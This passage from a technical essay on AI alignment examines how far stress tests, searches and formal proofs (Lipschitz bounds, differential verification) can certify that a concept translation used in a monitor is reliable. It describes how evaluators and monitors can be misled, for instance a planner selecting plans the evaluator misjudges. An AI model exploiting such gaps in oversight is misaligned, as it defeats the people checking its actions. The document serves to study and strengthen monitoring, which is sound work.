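People also have to be able to answer the questions correctly. If the candidates disagree about whether a camera shows the real diamond, a person who sees only the video will side with the wrong one. This person is the evaluator of Theorem 5.2, who is reliable throughout training but mistaken on the new case. Questions therefore work best where someone can check the facts independently, for instance by walking into the vault.

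Christiano and colleagues suggest a goal that is easier to translate than a complete account of human values. The system would score outcomes by whether people stay safe and keep their options open, and would leave people in the future to decide what to aim for. Christiano and colleagues think this would require only mundane, unambiguous facts about each possible outcome. The translation would still have to distinguish people who are safe from people who only look safe.

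An agent also has to defer before it acts. The tree-chopping agent always got accurate feedback, but where the forest could not grow back, the feedback that mattered came after the last tree was gone.

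## What can passing a stress test establish?

Before anyone relies on a translation T in a monitor or a goal, they need to know what a clean test result means. That depends on whether the tester drew inputs at random, searched for inputs with a large D, or proved an upper bound on D for every input in some region.

### No failures in a random sample

Suppose an input counts as a failure if D is above 0.5, and a tester finds no failures among n inputs. If the true failure rate is p and the inputs are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

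(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Cook (2010) derives this "rule of three" in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. If 3,000 inputs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million inputs without a failure. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

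The rule limits the underlying failure rate. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that people have wrongly treated 3 as an upper limit on the number of failures in a future sample too. If the true rate is one in a thousand, another 3,000 inputs will contain more than three failures about 35% of the time.

Independence is easy to overstate with language models. A tester who reads 30 tokens from each of 100 documents has 3,000 readings. But if readings from the same document tend to fail together, the effective sample size is closer to 100, and the limit is closer to 3% than to 0.1%.

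The limit also applies only to the population the tester sampled. If no input is more than ten times as common in a new population than in the old one, the failure rate there is at most ten times the original limit, or 1% in this example. If the new population contains inputs that the old one lacked, such as red 1s, the sample gives no limit.

A planner favours plans whose scores are too high, so picking the best of N random plans can make a misjudged plan up to N times as likely. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the chance that a random plan is misjudged is 0.001. For a planner that chooses among 1,000 plans, the limit is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the tests don't rule out that it always picks a misjudged plan. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300,000 clean tests.

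### A search that finds nothing

The largest D that a search finds is a lower bound on the worst case, which could be much larger. A search that finds no large D may be too weak to find one.

A comparison of software tools shows how often a search can miss a counterexample that exists. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) tested whether the outputs of a digit classifier and a copy with 5% of its neurons removed ever differed by more than 1 within small regions around test images. Each tool had two minutes for each of 701 regions. Their own tool, VeryDiff, proved that the outputs never differed by more than 1 in 352 regions and found counterexamples in 62. α,β-CROWN, a general-purpose tool, proved this for only 175 regions but found counterexamples in 110. VeryDiff therefore missed an existing counterexample in at least 48 regions. Teuber and colleagues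 suspect that α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples because it uses techniques from adversarial attacks.

A tester can check the strength of a search by running it on a translation with a known fault, such as one fitted only on matched coloured digits. If the search can't find the red 1 there, its failure to find faults in other translations is weak evidence that they have none.

### Proving a limit on D

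Suppose D can't change by more than L for each unit of distance between inputs. Then every input within distance r of x has a D of at most

D(x) + Lr.

The smallest such L is called the Lipschitz constant. If D(x) is 0.1 and L is 2, D is at most 0.3 within a distance of 0.1 from x. If the readout runs from 0 to 1, D cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless beyond a distance of 0.45. In a greyscale digit with 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, changing every pixel by 8 brightness levels out of 255 already moves the input by 0.88.

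Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large networks. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the most popular substitute. For each layer, take the largest factor by which its weights can stretch the difference between two inputs, and multiply these factors together. If the products are K_S for the source up to the stitch and K_R for the receiver up to the same point, then for a linear readout

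L ≤ ‖w‖ ( ‖M‖ K_S + K_R ),

where ‖M‖ is the largest stretch of the translation's matrix. The table shows what happens if ‖w‖ and ‖M‖ are 1, D(x) is 0.1, and every layer stretches differences by at most 2.

| Layers in each network before the stitch | Bound on L | Change to every pixel at which the bound reaches 1 (brightness levels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 0.004 |
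| 20 | about 2.1 million | 0.000004 |

A pixel can't change by a fraction of a level, so with four layers the bound already gives no information about a one-level change to the whole image.

The product bound is loose because it assumes that every layer stretches the same difference as much as it can. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed a product bound of 389 for a small classifier with two input numbers, while the steepest slope among a million sampled points was 144. For ResNet50, the product bound exceeded the steepest slope they found by about 40 orders of magnitude. The true Lipschitz constant is probably much nearer the sampled value, but a sampled value is only a lower bound and can't be used in a proof. They give no upper bound for vision transformers, because attention, which language models also use, multiplies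 parts of the input by each other.

Syed and Hu's formulas give tighter bounds than the product and are nearly as fast to compute, but the tightest practical methods don't yet scale to very large networks.

### Proving that two networks agree

The formula for L adds the source's and the receiver's changes together, as if they always moved the readings apart. Differential verification avoids this by following both networks at once and bounding the difference between them at every layer. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, use it to prove that two networks f and f′ satisfy

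|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in a region.

Bounding the difference between two functions directly can give a tighter bound than bounding each function separately. For example, suppose the functions are 2.1x and 2x, with x between −1 and 1. Bounding each separately and subtracting allows a difference of up to 4.1. But x is the same in both functions, so the difference is 0.1x, which is never larger than 0.1 in size.

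In a network, if y₁ and y₂ are the two states at some layer and the next layer has weights W₁ and W₂, the difference becomes

W₁(y₁ − y₂) + (W₁ − W₂) y₂.

Both terms stay small if the networks have nearly the same weights. The method has to approximate whenever a neuron could be either on or off within the region. If the resulting bound is too loose, the method splits the region and computes a new bound for each part.

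Paulsen and colleagues compared networks with copies rounded from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. They proved 745 of 842 properties, while no other tool proved more than 413. But on the largest network, they proved only 22 of 100 properties when every pixel could change by 3 grey levels. In *NeuroDiff*, Paulsen and Wang (2020) tightened the approximations and extended the proofs to changes of 6 levels on the same network. Bounds still loosen quickly as the input region grows. Before splitting the region, they could prove an average bound (ε) on the output difference of 0.20 at 3 levels, but only 1.30 at 8.

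*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement and certifies that the networks agree on a stated share of a region, such as 99.99%. On photographs, the regions it could certify had a radius only 9–20% larger than those from a worst-case proof. This weaker guarantee also offers little protection against an attacker, who will look for inputs in the remaining 0.01%.

| Work | How the second network differs | Largest network | Region around each image |
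|---|---|---|---|
| Paulsen and colleagues | Rounded weights | 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 3 grey levels on every pixel |
| Paulsen and Wang | Rounded weights | 4 layers of 1,024 | 6 grey levels on every pixel |
| Teuber and colleagues | Some neurons removed | 3 layers of 1,024 | 3–6 grey levels on every pixel, or any change to 15–24 pixels |
| Li and colleagues | Some neurons removed | 5 layers of 2,048 | A box around the image, allowing 0.01% exceptions |

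Covering the whole input space is harder still. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, adapted the method to check whether small changes to any input alter a single network's confident answers. They handled networks with one layer of 500 neurons or six layers of 50, whereas earlier tools for this task managed about 15 neurons.

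Tools that scale to large networks are usually sound but incomplete, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains. If such a tool reports a proof, the property holds, but the tool may fail to prove a true property. Even soundness is conditional, since none of the available tools for comparing networks has a principled way to account for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, as Teuber and colleagues note.

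### Could a verifier check a stitched network?

In principle, a standard verifier could bound the signed gap G(x), at least for small networks. An affine translation T and a linear readout are ordinary network layers, so a tester can join them with the source and the receiver into one network that outputs G(x). In practice, the bounds may be far too loose. Paulsen and colleagues joined two identical copies of a network in this way, and neither of the verifiers they tried could prove that the copies agreed. One ran for several hours before timing out.

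Differential verification would help only with the part of a stitched network after the stitch. There, both computations use the receiver's layers, so the weight difference W₁ − W₂ is zero. Before the stitch, neuron 12 in the source need not correspond to neuron 12 in the receiver, so the weight difference is about as large as the weights themselves, and tracking the difference between the two computations gains little. D depends entirely on what happens up to the stitch, so differential verification would be of little use for D.

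Two cases look easier. If the source is an updated version of the receiver, their neurons do correspond and T should be close to the identity, which is the situation of a monitor after a small round of fine-tuning. A tester could also compare two translations T₁ and T₂ from the same source. For a linear readout, their scores differ by

w·( (M₁ − M₂) h + b₁ − b₂ ),

which is a linear function of one network's state, so a verifier for single networks could bound it. None of these studies tried either case, and their largest network had about 10,000 neurons.

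The regions are also too small to cover many of the errors that matter. None of the regions above includes a change as large as turning a green background red, so a tester could prove that D is small around every matched digit in a collection and still not know whether it is small for the red 1.

### Refitting on the failures found

When a test finds failures, adding them to the fitting data and refitting T can help only if the source network's state contains the concept. Even then, refitting can make other errors worse.

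Suppose the source's state holds shape s, colour k and line thickness t, each 1 or −1, and all three are equal in every fitting example. The receiver's concept depends only on s. The translation with the smallest weights gives each feature a weight of 1/3. A search then finds a red digit 1, for which k differs from s and t, and the tester adds it to the fitting data and refits. The translation with the smallest weights now gives shape and thickness 1/2 each and colour 0.

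| Input | s, k, t | D before refitting | D after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red 1 | 1, −1, 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 with the wrong thickness | 1, 1, −1 | 0.67 | 1 |

The tester therefore needs to search again for failures of the new T, from new starting points, because retesting the old failures would show only that D is now 0 on the red 1.

Those failures also can no longer test T, because T, like a probe, can fit a few hundred inputs exactly without learning anything that applies to others. Holding some failures back helps only if they differ enough from the ones used for fitting. A search may produce hundreds of versions of one image of a red 1, and a random split would put near-copies on both sides. It's better to keep all versions of the same starting image on one side of the split, and to hold out whole kinds of failure as well.

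Repeated testing also weakens the 3/n limit. If the true failure rate is one in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing no failures. A tester who tries 20 versions of T, each with this failure rate and each on a new sample of 3,000, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one sample with no failures. To allow for 20 attempts, the limit should be about 6/n instead of 3/n. If the tester reuses one sample to decide how to change T, that correction is not enough. The simplest remedy is to set aside a final sample and use it only once.

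### What a test report should state

To interpret "no failures found", a reader needs to know which kinds of inputs the tester tried and how hard they searched for failures. The entries below are invented examples for a translation of the concept "digit 1" on coloured digits.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Fitting data, including known gaps | 50,000 digits, one in ten with a random colour; no patterned backgrounds |
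| Definition of failure, fixed in advance | D above 0.5 |
| Ordinary inputs | Average D 0.01 and largest D 0.42 on 3,000 new digits; no failures, so a rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence |
| Shifted and rare inputs, by group | 300 images for each of the 100 pairs of digit and colour; worst pair 12 failures, average 0.4 |
| Search method, limits and budget | 1,000 starting images, 500 steps each, any change to shape or colour; largest D 0.93 |
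| Controls | The same search found the red 1 from 98% of starts on a translation known to use colour; random changes of the same size never raised D above 0.5 |
| Proofs, with their regions | D below 0.5 for 40 of 100 images when every pixel can change by 1 level |
| History | Third version of T; failures from two earlier searches are in the fitting data; the 3,000 new digits were used once |
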